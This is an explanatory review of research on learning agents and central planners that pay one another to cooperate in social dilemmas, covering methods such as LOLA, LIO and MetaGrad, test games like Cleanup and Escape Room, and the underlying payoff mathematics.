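# Agents and planners that learn to pay others to cooperate in social dilemmas

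## Social dilemmas between learning agents, and how a payment changes them

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off when everyone does. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face one, and so do farmers who share an irrigation ditch that somebody has to clear. People often escape such dilemmas by fining or taxing the selfish choice, or by rewarding the alternative. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Machine-learning researchers study a version in which artificial agents learn by trial and error, and whoever hands out the rewards has to learn as well. That may be a central planner outside the game or one of the agents playing it.

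### Greed, fear and the size of a bonus

The simplest model is a matrix game in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. A matrix lists what each player earns for each combination of choices. If the game is symmetric, the matrix contains only four distinct payoffs. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker's payoff).

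Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, use the standard test for whether such a game is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), must beat being exploited (R > S), and must beat taking turns at exploiting each other (R greater than the average of T and S). The players must also have some reason to defect. Either exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one, or defecting against a defector pays more than being its victim. The difference T − R measures the first motive, greed, and P − S measures the other, fear. Three well-known games combine them differently:

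| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Stag Hunt, a player defects only out of worry that the other will. Once both cooperate, neither gains by switching, so a payment may only have to get them to start cooperating. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to resolve, because a player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

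In this game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more in both cases. Suppose any player who cooperates receives a bonus b. Cooperating then earns 3 + b against a cooperator and b against a defector, so any b above 1 makes cooperation the better move in both cases, which game theory calls a dominant strategy. In general, the bonus has to exceed both greed and fear. A penalty of the same size on defection would have the same effect on the choice.

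Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, derive the same threshold for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 for R, S, T and P. Because their payer may also reward defection, perhaps by mistake, the payment for cooperating must exceed the payment for defecting by more than 1.

How to count the cost of the bonus depends on who pays it. Social welfare here means the sum of all players' extrinsic rewards, which they earn from the game itself before any payment. In the example, it rises from 2 under mutual defection to 6 under mutual cooperation. If an outside planner pays each cooperator 1.5, it spends 3 in total, so welfare minus incentives is 3, still more than 2. With a bonus of 2 each, there would be no improvement. If the players pay each other instead, the transfers cancel out and both keep their 3.

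A payment can also make both players better off without leading to mutual cooperation. If only player A offers a payment, giving player B 1.5 for cooperating, then B does best to cooperate and A does best to defect. A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and B gets 1.5. Both get more than under mutual defection, but their total is 4, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

### Agents that learn, and dilemmas that take time

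The players so far could read the payoff table, but the agents in this field have to use reinforcement learning to discover which actions bring high payoffs. At each step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. This rule is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The agent tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones. When several agents share an environment, and their joint actions determine both what happens next and what each of them earns, the setting is called a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses this framework for the whole field.

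Many of these agents learn by policy gradient. The agent plays for a while, then adjusts its parameters slightly to make actions that brought more reward than usual more likely and other actions less likely. An agent that improves its own reward this way without accounting for the other agents' learning is called a naive learner.

If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, raising p changes the first player's expected payoff at the rate 3q − 4q − (1 − q) = −1, whatever q is. Every update therefore lowers p. With the bonus, the rate becomes b − 1, so updates raise p when b exceeds 1, the same threshold above which cooperation is the better move.

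Repeating the game does not lead naive learners to cooperate, although in principle it could. When the same two players meet repeatedly, both can do well with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on a repeated game in which constant cooperation earns −1 per round and constant defection −2. The learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs.

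A single move is also a crude picture of cooperation, because behaviour such as overfishing plays out over a whole season. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) raised this objection and proposed a definition that covers such behaviour. It starts with a Markov game and two sets of policies, one classed as cooperative and the other as defecting. The policies play against each other, and their average long-run rewards are entered in a two-by-two table. If the resulting R, S, T and P meet the conditions for a matrix-game social dilemma, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. Classifying the policies takes some judgement, since cooperativeness comes in degrees. In a fruit-gathering game, for instance, Leibo and colleagues measured how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival, and used thresholds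 on that rate to separate cooperative policies from defecting ones.

The table does not show that some strategies are harder to learn than others. Leibo and colleagues found that their gathering game and a hunting game both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a change that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other. Agents have to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which one to prefer. A bonus that is large enough according to the table may therefore have little effect on an agent that has not yet learned how to cooperate.

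*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition of a social dilemma to any number of players. It compares what a cooperator and a defector earn for each possible number of other cooperators. Fear means that defecting earns more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it earns more when many do.

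### The games researchers use as tests

Four games recur in the experiments on payments, and their rules shape what a result in them can mean.

Yang and colleagues built **Escape Room** to isolate the need for payment. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only if M of them pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. An agent that then goes through the door earns 10 and ends the episode. If too few pull, every agent that changed position loses 1. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9; with three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8. An agent can only lose by going to the lever, so it has no reason to go unless another agent pays it more than 1. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome is a division of labour, because nobody would use the door if everyone pulled the lever.

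In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard. The apples depend on a river elsewhere on the map, which fills with waste. As waste builds up, the apples' growth rate falls linearly to zero, and each episode begins with so much waste that nothing grows. Some agents therefore have to leave the orchard and clean the river while the others pick apples. Hughes and colleagues class this as a public goods dilemma and ran it with five agents that could also penalise one another. Yang and colleagues used two agents on much smaller maps, removed the beam for penalising others, and fixed the direction in which agents face, so that cleaning always requires a trip to the river.

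In **Coin**, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear at random. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents that pick up every coin they can get 0 on average, because each coin earns 1 point but half of them take 2 points from the other agent. Agents that leave each other's coins alone keep every point they earn. The share of collected coins that match the collector's colour therefore measures cooperation.

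**Harvest.** Apples again earn 1 each, but they grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Hughes and colleagues call this a commons dilemma, in which agents cooperate by holding back, whereas in Cleanup they cooperate by doing a chore. They used five agents, episodes of 1,000 steps and a beam that fines its target. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve agents and 250 steps, subtracts 0.01 from every agent's reward at each step, and includes a beam that puts its target out of action for 25 steps. It also uses Coin with four agents. Two papers that report results in Harvest or Cleanup may therefore be using rather different games, and their scores are not directly comparable.

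### Why learning to pay is hard

An agent that must learn from experience what bonus is sufficient faces a timing problem, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with the two-agent Escape Room. Suppose agent A can send agent B a reward of 2 whenever it sees B go for the lever. B must first try the lever by chance. It then receives the payment, and its next update makes it slightly more likely to pull the lever again. B pulls reliably enough for A to benefit only after many such updates. However, standard reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow within the same episode. If giving reduces A's own reward, the loss is immediate, while most of the benefit comes in later episodes, which A's learning rule does not take into account.

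The delay can be long even in a tiny game. Baumann and colleagues give each player a single parameter that sets its probability of cooperating, and a step size of 0.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with a bonus of 2 and exact gradients, a player that starts with a 10% chance of cooperating needs about 1,300 updates to reach 50%. Its first update raises the chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

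A planner faces the same obstacle. Its payments change only what the players receive, while social welfare, the sum of extrinsic rewards, depends on what the players do. Because the players' policies are fixed within an episode, Baumann and colleagues point out that paying more has exactly zero effect on the current episode's welfare. They therefore have their planner look one update ahead, since payments affect welfare only through the players' next updates.

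The idea of looking ahead comes from opponent shaping, a family of methods in which an agent deliberately influences how others learn. Opponent shaping began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method by Foerster and colleagues. A naive learner improves its return V¹(θ¹, θ²), where θ¹ and θ² are its own and the other agent's parameters, and treats θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step the other agent is about to take if it is a naive learner. Because that step depends on the first agent's behaviour, the LOLA agent can compute how a change in its own policy would alter the other's update and, through it, its own reward. This is called differentiating through learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round. In Coin, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their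 own colour.

LOLA involves no payments. Its agents shape each other only through their moves in the game, and they do it for their own benefit, which may not benefit the others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, among agents built on large language models, shaping agents steered their partners into being exploited in some games and towards an outcome that was good for both in others. A payment acts more directly because it becomes part of the reward that the recipient is learning to maximise, and the giver does not have to change its own moves to influence the recipient.

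To look ahead, the basic form of LOLA also needs access to the other agent's parameters. When Foerster and colleagues had the agents estimate these from observed behaviour (opponent modelling), the share of own-colour coins dropped to around 60%. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA often reverts to constant defection when the policies are neural networks, even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Part of the reason is that LOLA computes different updates for networks that behave identically but have different parameters.

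An agent can also shape others without differentiating through their learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe a second family of methods that lengthens the horizon, so that one "episode" for the shaping agent spans many of its partner's updates and includes the delayed effect of its actions. They object that differentiating through learning ties an agent to a rigid assumption about how the other learns, and that this assumption is false when the other is also looking ahead. Their own agents use neither method. They remember the whole episode and train against a varied mix of partners, half of the time other learners and half of the time fixed strategies drawn at random. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to cooperate without payments, but they defected when trained without the varied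 mix. This is only one small game, but it shows that agents can learn to cooperate in a social dilemma without payments or an explicit model of how others learn.

Methods that use payments differ mainly in who pays and whether the payer models how the recipients learn. A planner can aim to improve the whole group's welfare, but someone has to give it the authority and funds, whereas an agent inside the game pays only where it expects to gain. If the payer models the recipient's learning, it can trace how an incentive changes the recipient's next update and what effect that has later, provided it has or can estimate enough information about the recipient. Without such a model, the payer must either learn from outcomes over many episodes or follow a rule that someone else has fixed in advance.

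## A central planner that anticipates how the players will learn

A planner that knows how the players learn can predict how a payment will affect them. The planner that Baumann and colleagues built predicts the players' next learning update and chooses its payments based on the welfare it expects to result.

After observing what the players do, the planner adds a reward or a penalty to each player's extrinsic reward. If it could pay without limit, it would not need to learn. Baumann and colleagues point out that it could pay each player the sum of what the others earned, so that every player would be maximising social welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the planner would have to pay each player 3 for as long as both cooperate, as much as each earns from the game itself. A planner that learns can look for a way to pay less.

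### Welfare after the next update

Take two players with policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected extrinsic rewards, and let V = V₁ + V₂ be social welfare, with incentives not subtracted. The planner's own parameters, φ, determine the incentives, and U₁ and U₂ are the incentives that the players can expect to receive. Both players are naive learners, so player 1 changes its parameters by

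Δθ₁ = η (∇₁V₁ + ∇₁U₁)

Here η is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, which gives the direction in which a small change in θ₁ raises a quantity fastest. Player 2 updates the same way.

The planner wants to maximise welfare after both updates, V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the updates are small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this well. It takes present welfare and adds, for each player, the change in parameters multiplied by the rate at which welfare responds to them:

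V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ · ∇₁V + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V

Most of this does not depend on φ. Present welfare does not, because the players' current policies are already fixed. The rates ∇₁V and ∇₂V depend only on the game and those same policies. Even within Δθ₁, the part that comes from the game, ∇₁V₁, stays the same whatever the planner pays. Only the incentive terms are left, so the planner moves φ in the direction

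η (∇φ∇₁U₁) · ∇₁V + η (∇φ∇₂U₂) · ∇₂V

The first factor in each product measures how a player's next update changes with the planner's parameters, and the second measures how welfare changes with that player's parameters. Each additional player adds another such term.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected reward is 1 − p + 3q. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so welfare is 2 + 2p + 2q. If the planner's only parameter is a bonus b for cooperating, player 1's total reward changes with p at the rate b − 1, while welfare changes with p at the rate 2. The players in the experiment set p through a parameter θ, with p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), which multiplies both rates by p(1 − p). Player 1's next update therefore changes welfare by about 2η(b − 1)[p(1 − p)]², and each extra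 unit of bonus adds 2η[p(1 − p)]² to that change. This amount is positive, so the planner raises the bonus.

This last expression does not depend on the current size of the bonus, and that is the best argument for modelling the players' learning. Suppose b is only 0.2. Both players are still learning to defect, and a planner that judged its payments by whether cooperation was rising would conclude that they were useless. The planner that looks ahead can compute that cooperation would fall more slowly at 0.3. It can therefore tell that a larger bonus would help long before its payments are large enough to produce any cooperation, and it keeps raising the bonus until b passes 1 and the trend reverses.

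The planner's learning signal weakens as the players settle into defecting, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p, the chance of cooperation, approaches 0. At a 1% chance of cooperation, an extra unit of bonus raises next-step welfare about 360 times less than it does at 25%. The planner therefore has to raise the bonus above the threshold before the players almost always defect.

### Results in matrix games

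Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. All three games had R = 3 and P = 1 but differed in T and S. Each player began with a 0.25 probability of cooperating. The planner was a single-layer neural network that used exact gradients and could raise or lower each player's payoff by at most 3. Training lasted 4,000 episodes, and the results are averages over ten runs. Incentives are not subtracted from the welfare figures, which would reach 6 under full cooperation.

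| Game | T | S | Mutual cooperation, no planner | Mutual cooperation, planner | Welfare, no planner | Welfare, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 2.024 | 5.975 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 5.44 | 5.995 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 2.00 | 5.964 |

The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the hardest of the three games to resolve, is the most impressive. In Chicken, the jump in mutual cooperation overstates how much the planner helped. Without the planner, one player usually ended up cooperating while the other defected, which already gave the pair a combined payoff of 3.5 + 2 = 5.5. The planner added only about half a point to that total.

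The failure in Stag Hunt depends on how often the players cooperate at the start. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better move once the other player cooperates more than half the time. Players that start out cooperating 25% of the time move towards defection, but a bonus of just over 0.5 is enough to reverse this, and the bonus they need shrinks as they cooperate more. Once they cooperate more than half the time, they would keep moving towards cooperation without a bonus.

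Baumann and colleagues also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players, who learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent. They conclude that the approach scales easily to larger groups, but their game is an easy test of that claim. A player earns 3 if everyone cooperates, 1 if everyone defects, 4 as the only defector and 0 as the only cooperator, and payoffs between these extremes change linearly with the number of cooperators. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by exactly 1, however many others cooperate, and raises the payoff of each of the nine others by a third of a point, or 3 in total. The planner faces the same problem as in the two-player game, once for each of the ten players. A game in which the value of cooperating depends on who else cooperates, as in Escape Room, would be a harder test.

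The planner also changed its method during training. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation until greed and fear, calculated with the incentives included, both dropped below zero and the game was no longer a dilemma. Later it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on penalties for defection. Because the players rarely defected by then, the incentives it handed out fell towards zero.

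This switch follows from a small term in the planner's objective, not from an explicit rule. The term subtracts an amount that grows with the expected size of the incentives, whether they are rewards or penalties. A reward for cooperating and an equal penalty for defecting steer the players equally well, but how often the planner has to apply each depends on how often the players cooperate. When they cooperate 25% of the time, the expected reward is a third as large as the expected penalty; when they cooperate 99% of the time, it is 99 times as large. Baumann and colleagues weighted the term with a cost coefficient of 0.0002. At 99% cooperation, the deduction for an additional unit of reward is about 70 times the welfare that unit would add over the next update, whereas an additional unit of penalty still adds slightly more welfare than is deducted for it.

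### From single moves to whole episodes

In a matrix game, a player's entire policy is one number and the planner can compute its gradients exactly. In a sequential social dilemma, players train neural networks on noisy experience, and a payment affects later welfare through many moves.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried the same rule on Coin, with two agents on a three-by-three grid and episodes of 100 steps. The planner saw all the agents' observations and actions and used the same value functions as the learners (their running estimates of future reward). Baumann also clipped unusually large updates to keep the planner's training steady. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, welfare (again with incentives not subtracted) rose above zero, the level that indiscriminate coin-collecting produces, but the amount varied widely between runs and none reached full cooperation.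 In one run, one agent ended up far below zero. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing agents for picking up coins of any colour. The limit on incentives, which was 1 per agent, may also have contributed, because a penalty of 1 only just cancels the point that an agent earns by taking the other's coin.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, designed a planner called MetaGrad for these longer games. They state the planner's problem on two levels. On the lower level, each agent finds the policy that maximises its own total reward under the current incentive function. On the upper level, the planner chooses the incentive function so that the resulting policies yield the highest welfare, minus the cost of the incentives. MetaGrad adjusts the incentives after every update by the agents,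 because solving the problem literally would mean training them to completion after every small adjustment, which would take far too much experience.

Each round of training has three stages:

1. The agents play an episode, receive their incentives, and update their policies.
2. The updated agents play a new episode, called the validation trajectory.
3. The planner measures welfare in the new episode and traces it back, through the agents' update, to the incentives that they received in the first one.

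The agents then use the new episode for their next update, so the measurement requires no extra play. The term "validation" comes from ordinary machine learning, where researchers train a model on one set of data and test it on another. Here, the incentives are part of the training data, and the test is how well the agents behave after learning from it. The 2018 rule predicts the update's effect from the slope of welfare at the players' old parameters, without such a test. MetaGrad measures the slope at the new parameters, using what the updated agents did.

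Yang, Wang and colleagues adapt proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third stage. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of experience can move a policy. For each joint action in the validation trajectory, the planner estimates the advantage, which is how much better for welfare the action was than the agents' usual behaviour in that situation. It also computes how changing the incentive function would have changed the action's probability through the agents' update. It then adjusts the incentive function to make advantageous actions more likely, with a clipping rule to limit overly large steps. Ordinary PPO adjusts the policy's own parameters in this way, and Yang, Wang and colleagues show that the usual justification for the method still holds when incentive parameters replace the policy parameters.

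Unlike welfare, the total cost of the incentives depends directly on the planner's parameters, so it needs separate treatment. In Escape Room, MetaGrad uses a separate optimiser for this cost, with a learning rate about a thirteenth of the main one's.

The incentive function in Escape Room is a neural network that takes in every agent's position and chosen action and produces three incentives between 0 and 2, one for each place an agent can move to. Each agent receives the incentive for the move it makes. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best result is for three agents to leave with 10 each while the other two lose 1 each and receive incentives of barely more than 1 each, for a total of 30 − 2 − 2 = 26 after subtracting the incentives. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, the same calculation gives 50 − 5 − 5 = 40. MetaGrad reached approximately 26 and 40. In a two-agent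 version, the agent that ended up at the lever received just over 1 during most of training, and the incentives for the agent that left by the door fell to zero. A planner trained by standard reinforcement learning failed in nearly every run.

*IQ-Flow* (2023), which introduces a rival planner, includes a separate implementation of MetaGrad that also reached the optimum with five agents. The paper gives the optimum as 28 for five agents and 45 for ten because it does not subtract the incentives. The rival planner reached both totals faster than MetaGrad.

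Yang, Wang and colleagues tested two agents in Cleanup on a seven-by-seven map. MetaGrad learned to pay one agent to clean the river while the other picked apples, and welfare rose to a high level. Under a standard reinforcement learning planner, the agents occasionally fired the cleaning beam but went straight for any apple that appeared. This is evidence that anticipating how agents will learn can work when they see only images and cooperation takes many steps.

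The researchers did part of the planner's work in advance. MetaGrad's incentive function in Cleanup has separate outputs for firing the cleaning beam, collecting apples and everything else, and the planner receives a signal that marks which agents have just cleaned. The planner still has to learn how much to reward cleaning, and when, but cleaning is already defined for it as a category of behaviour it might reward. If nobody knew beforehand which acts were cooperative, the planner would have to learn that too.

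Yang, Wang and colleagues also used MetaGrad to set income tax rates in a simulated economy, where agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses, and the planner divides the tax revenue equally among them. MetaGrad achieved a better combination of productivity and equality than either the US federal tax schedule or a standard reinforcement learning planner. However, in a variant where the agents first trained without taxes, one of MetaGrad's four runs collapsed late in training. The economy is not known to be a social dilemma, so the result is more relevant to how widely the method applies than to cooperation.

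The same paper compares MetaGrad with the 2018 rule in the two-agent Escape Room. The older rule learned more slowly and was numerically unstable, and Yang, Wang and colleagues stopped its runs at 6,000 episodes. They attribute the difference to MetaGrad using the incentives' actual effect on behaviour. That may well be part of the reason, but the comparison cannot confirm it. When the agents take one small step, the slope of welfare is almost the same before and after the step, so the validation trajectory should change the direction of the planner's update only a little. The comparison also used a single-layer linear network and a different learning algorithm for the agents than the main Escape Room experiments, to match the published code for the 2018 rule. The instability does seem real, since Baumann had similar trouble in Coin with a planner of his own design.

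### How far ahead to look

Both planners look only one update ahead, which distorts how they weigh costs. At the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, when both players cooperate 25% of the time, one more unit of bonus raises welfare after the next update by about 0.0014. With a cost coefficient of 1, which counts expected payments in full, the same unit would cost the planner about 0.35, or 250 times as much. The planner would never start paying, even though welfare could be close to 6 in every round a few thousand updates later. The tiny coefficient in the experiment makes up for the later benefits that the planner ignores. Someone has to tune this coefficient, and it doesn't measure the actual cost of the incentives.

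Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) also raise a theoretical objection in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*. A planner that follows the players' learning for only one or a few steps is not guaranteed to find the best incentives in general, because its gradient is inaccurate at every step. They argue that the planner should instead consider how incentives shift the equilibrium, the point at which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Their own planner also moves one step at a time alongside the players, but it estimates the shift in the equilibrium. It does this with a formula that is exact at the equilibrium, using the players' current strategies in place of their equilibrium ones. The estimate may be poor at first but improves as the players' strategies settle. For games with a single equilibrium, and under further technical conditions, they prove that incentives and strategies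 converge together to the optimum.

Yang, Wang and colleagues reply that a planner needs good incentives at the end of training. They see no obvious reason why the players' final response to each intermediate set of incentives should help the planner find those final incentives.

The Prisoner's Dilemma supports the case for looking one update ahead rather than to the end of learning. Players who have finished learning defect at any bonus below 1 and cooperate at any bonus above it. A planner that looked only at the end of learning would find that raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 changes nothing, so it would have no reason to raise it. The same increase has a measurable effect after one update. Equilibrium is a better guide where behaviour responds smoothly to payment, as in the pricing and traffic problems that Liu and colleagues have in mind, than where players switch from one extreme to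 the other. MetaGrad has no proof comparable to theirs, so the case for it rests on experiments. Its equations would allow the planner to look several updates ahead, but Yang, Wang and colleagues used a single update in every experiment, so their results do not show whether looking further ahead would help.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) prove that a planner paying many learners at once converges to a point where small changes in its payments bring no improvement, but their learners do not affect one another and so face no social dilemma. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show that the planner may not need to anticipate anyone's response in games with a single, well-behaved equilibrium. Their planner follows only the slope of the social cost. A planner that does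 compute the response usually has to know what the learner is trying to maximise. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods for a planner facing one learner still took that reward function as given, and propose estimating it from the learner's observed behaviour.

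## Self-interested agents that learn to pay one another

In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, all agents play the game and any of them can pay any other. Each pays only to raise its own extrinsic reward. LIO therefore doesn't need a planner such as MetaGrad, which works for the whole group and needs someone to give it the authority and money to do so.

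There is good reason to expect self-interest to be enough for players to pay each other to cooperate, at least when there are only two. Yang and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each can offer the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate and still gain. If both make that offer, both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each ends up with −1 instead of −2. Neither gains by withdrawing its offer. If player A did, player B would defect while A kept cooperating for B's payment, leaving A with about −3 + 1 = −2.

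*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies people who let learning agents play a repeated game for them. Each person first fixes a rule for what their agent will pay the others. The paper shows that in a wide range of games, at least one person gains by making such payments. As with the one-sided payment described earlier, the result need not be mutual cooperation. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's agent pays the other to cooperate while it keeps defecting, which raises player 1's earnings from 1/3 to almost 5/3.

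Kolumbus and colleagues hold the payment rules fixed while the agents learn, and do not settle how to find a good rule. LIO agents must learn one from experience, while the agents they pay are still learning and may be paying them too.

### One agent, two things to learn

Each LIO agent has a policy, which chooses its moves, and an incentive function, which sets its payments. The two have separate parameters and separate training objectives.

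The policy behaves like a naive learner. It treats any incentives it receives as extra reward and improves the total by policy gradient. If rⱼ is agent j's extrinsic reward at some step, and bᵢⱼ is what agent i pays it, then agent j's policy learns from

rⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ bᵢⱼ

The payment bᵢⱼ depends on what agent i observes, the actions the other agents have just chosen, and the parameters of agent i's incentive function, φᵢ. The incentive function is a neural network with one output for each other agent. Each output lies between zero and a ceiling, so an agent can reward others but cannot fine them. Yang and colleagues set the ceiling at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, high enough for a payment to outweigh what the recipient loses by cooperating. The agents still had to learn what to pay for and how much.

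An agent's payments are separate from its moves in the game, so it can pick an apple and reward its partner in the same step. The payment is not subtracted from the reward that its policy learns from. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be penalized for payments it does not decide on, so they penalize the incentive function instead.

The incentive function is trained to increase only the agent's extrinsic reward, not the payments it receives from others, because the policy already accounts for those. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested the same choice with its own payment method. When agents counted incoming payments while learning what to pay, they learned to reward one another constantly, regardless of what the others did. The payments outweighed the rewards from the game, and performance fell in every environment tested.

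### Play, update, play again

One round of LIO training has four steps:

1. All agents play an episode and pay one another according to their current incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its extrinsic rewards and the incentives it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to the extrinsic reward it earned in this new episode.

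MetaGrad later adapted this scheme for a central planner. The main difference is that MetaGrad's last step measures everyone's welfare, whereas a LIO agent measures only its own reward.

In symbols, agent i chooses φᵢ to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] − α Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bᵢⱼ(t)

The expectation on the left is agent i's extrinsic reward in the new episode. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum on the right is everything agent i paid out in the earlier episode, weighted by the cost coefficient α.

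The charge for payments depends directly on φᵢ, so its gradient is easy to compute. Extrinsic reward depends on φᵢ only through what the recipients have learned. Write θ′ⱼ for agent j's policy parameters after its update, and Vᵢ for the extrinsic reward that agent i can expect under the new policies. The chain rule then gives

∇φᵢ Vᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇φᵢ θ′ⱼ)ᵀ ∇θ′ⱼ Vᵢ

For each recipient, the formula multiplies the effect of the incentives on the recipient's learning by the effect of that learning on the giver.

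The effect on learning, ∇φᵢ θ′ⱼ, follows from the recipient's update rule. In a policy-gradient update, agent j raises the probability of each action it took in proportion to the total reward that followed. If agent i had paid slightly more after an action, agent j would have raised that action's probability slightly more.

The effect on the giver, ∇θ′ⱼ Vᵢ, is a policy gradient. Agent i uses the new episode to estimate how agent j's actions affect agent i's reward, rather than how its own actions do, as in the usual policy gradient.

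Suppose agent i pays agent j for going to the lever in Escape Room, and agent i gets out of the door more often when agent j is at the lever. The payment makes agent j more likely to go there, which helps agent i, so the payment rises. If agent i also pays for something that doesn't help it, the estimated benefit is around zero. Only the charge for paying then affects that payment, so it falls.

The sum has one term per recipient, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of other agents. Each giver calculates how its own payments alter the recipients' next update, but it does not anticipate that the others are revising their payments too. Yang and colleagues list this as an open problem, since existing theory on the convergence of such learning mostly assumes fixed rewards, while LIO agents keep changing one another's rewards.

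### What LIO changes about LOLA

A LOLA agent uses a single set of parameters both to earn reward and to influence what the other agent learns, and the move that would teach the other agent to cooperate may not be the one that earns the most now. A LIO agent can influence the other agent through its incentive function, which leaves its policy free to play the game as well as it can.

A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next learning step and uses a Taylor approximation to estimate how that step would affect its own reward. A LIO agent instead waits until the recipients have updated their policies, then measures the result in a new episode. This worked better than a one-episode variant in an asymmetric version of Escape Room.

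LOLA's formula is also incomplete. Changing agent 1's policy changes both how agent 2 shifts its policy and how much agent 1 gains from that shift. Foerster and colleagues include the first effect and leave the second to future work. For LIO the second effect is zero, because changing an agent's incentive function does not change that agent's own moves.

Unlike LOLA, however, LIO needs a way to add to another agent's reward. Yang and colleagues consider this realistic wherever side payments are possible. They also assume that a recipient cannot refuse a payment.

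### Why two LIO agents end up cooperating

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. To make the problem tractable, they give the agents no memory of earlier rounds, so each agent's policy is just its probability of cooperating, p for agent 1 and q for agent 2. Agent 1's incentive function is two numbers, the amounts c and d that agent 1 pays agent 2 for cooperating and defecting, respectively.

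In each round, agent 2 can expect −2 + 2p − q from the game, plus cq + d(1 − q) from agent 1. Its total changes with q at the rate c − d − 1. Apart from a constant that comes from discounting, one update with step size η therefore takes q to

q′ = q + η(c − d − 1)

Agent 2 becomes more cooperative if the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, and less cooperative if the gap is smaller.

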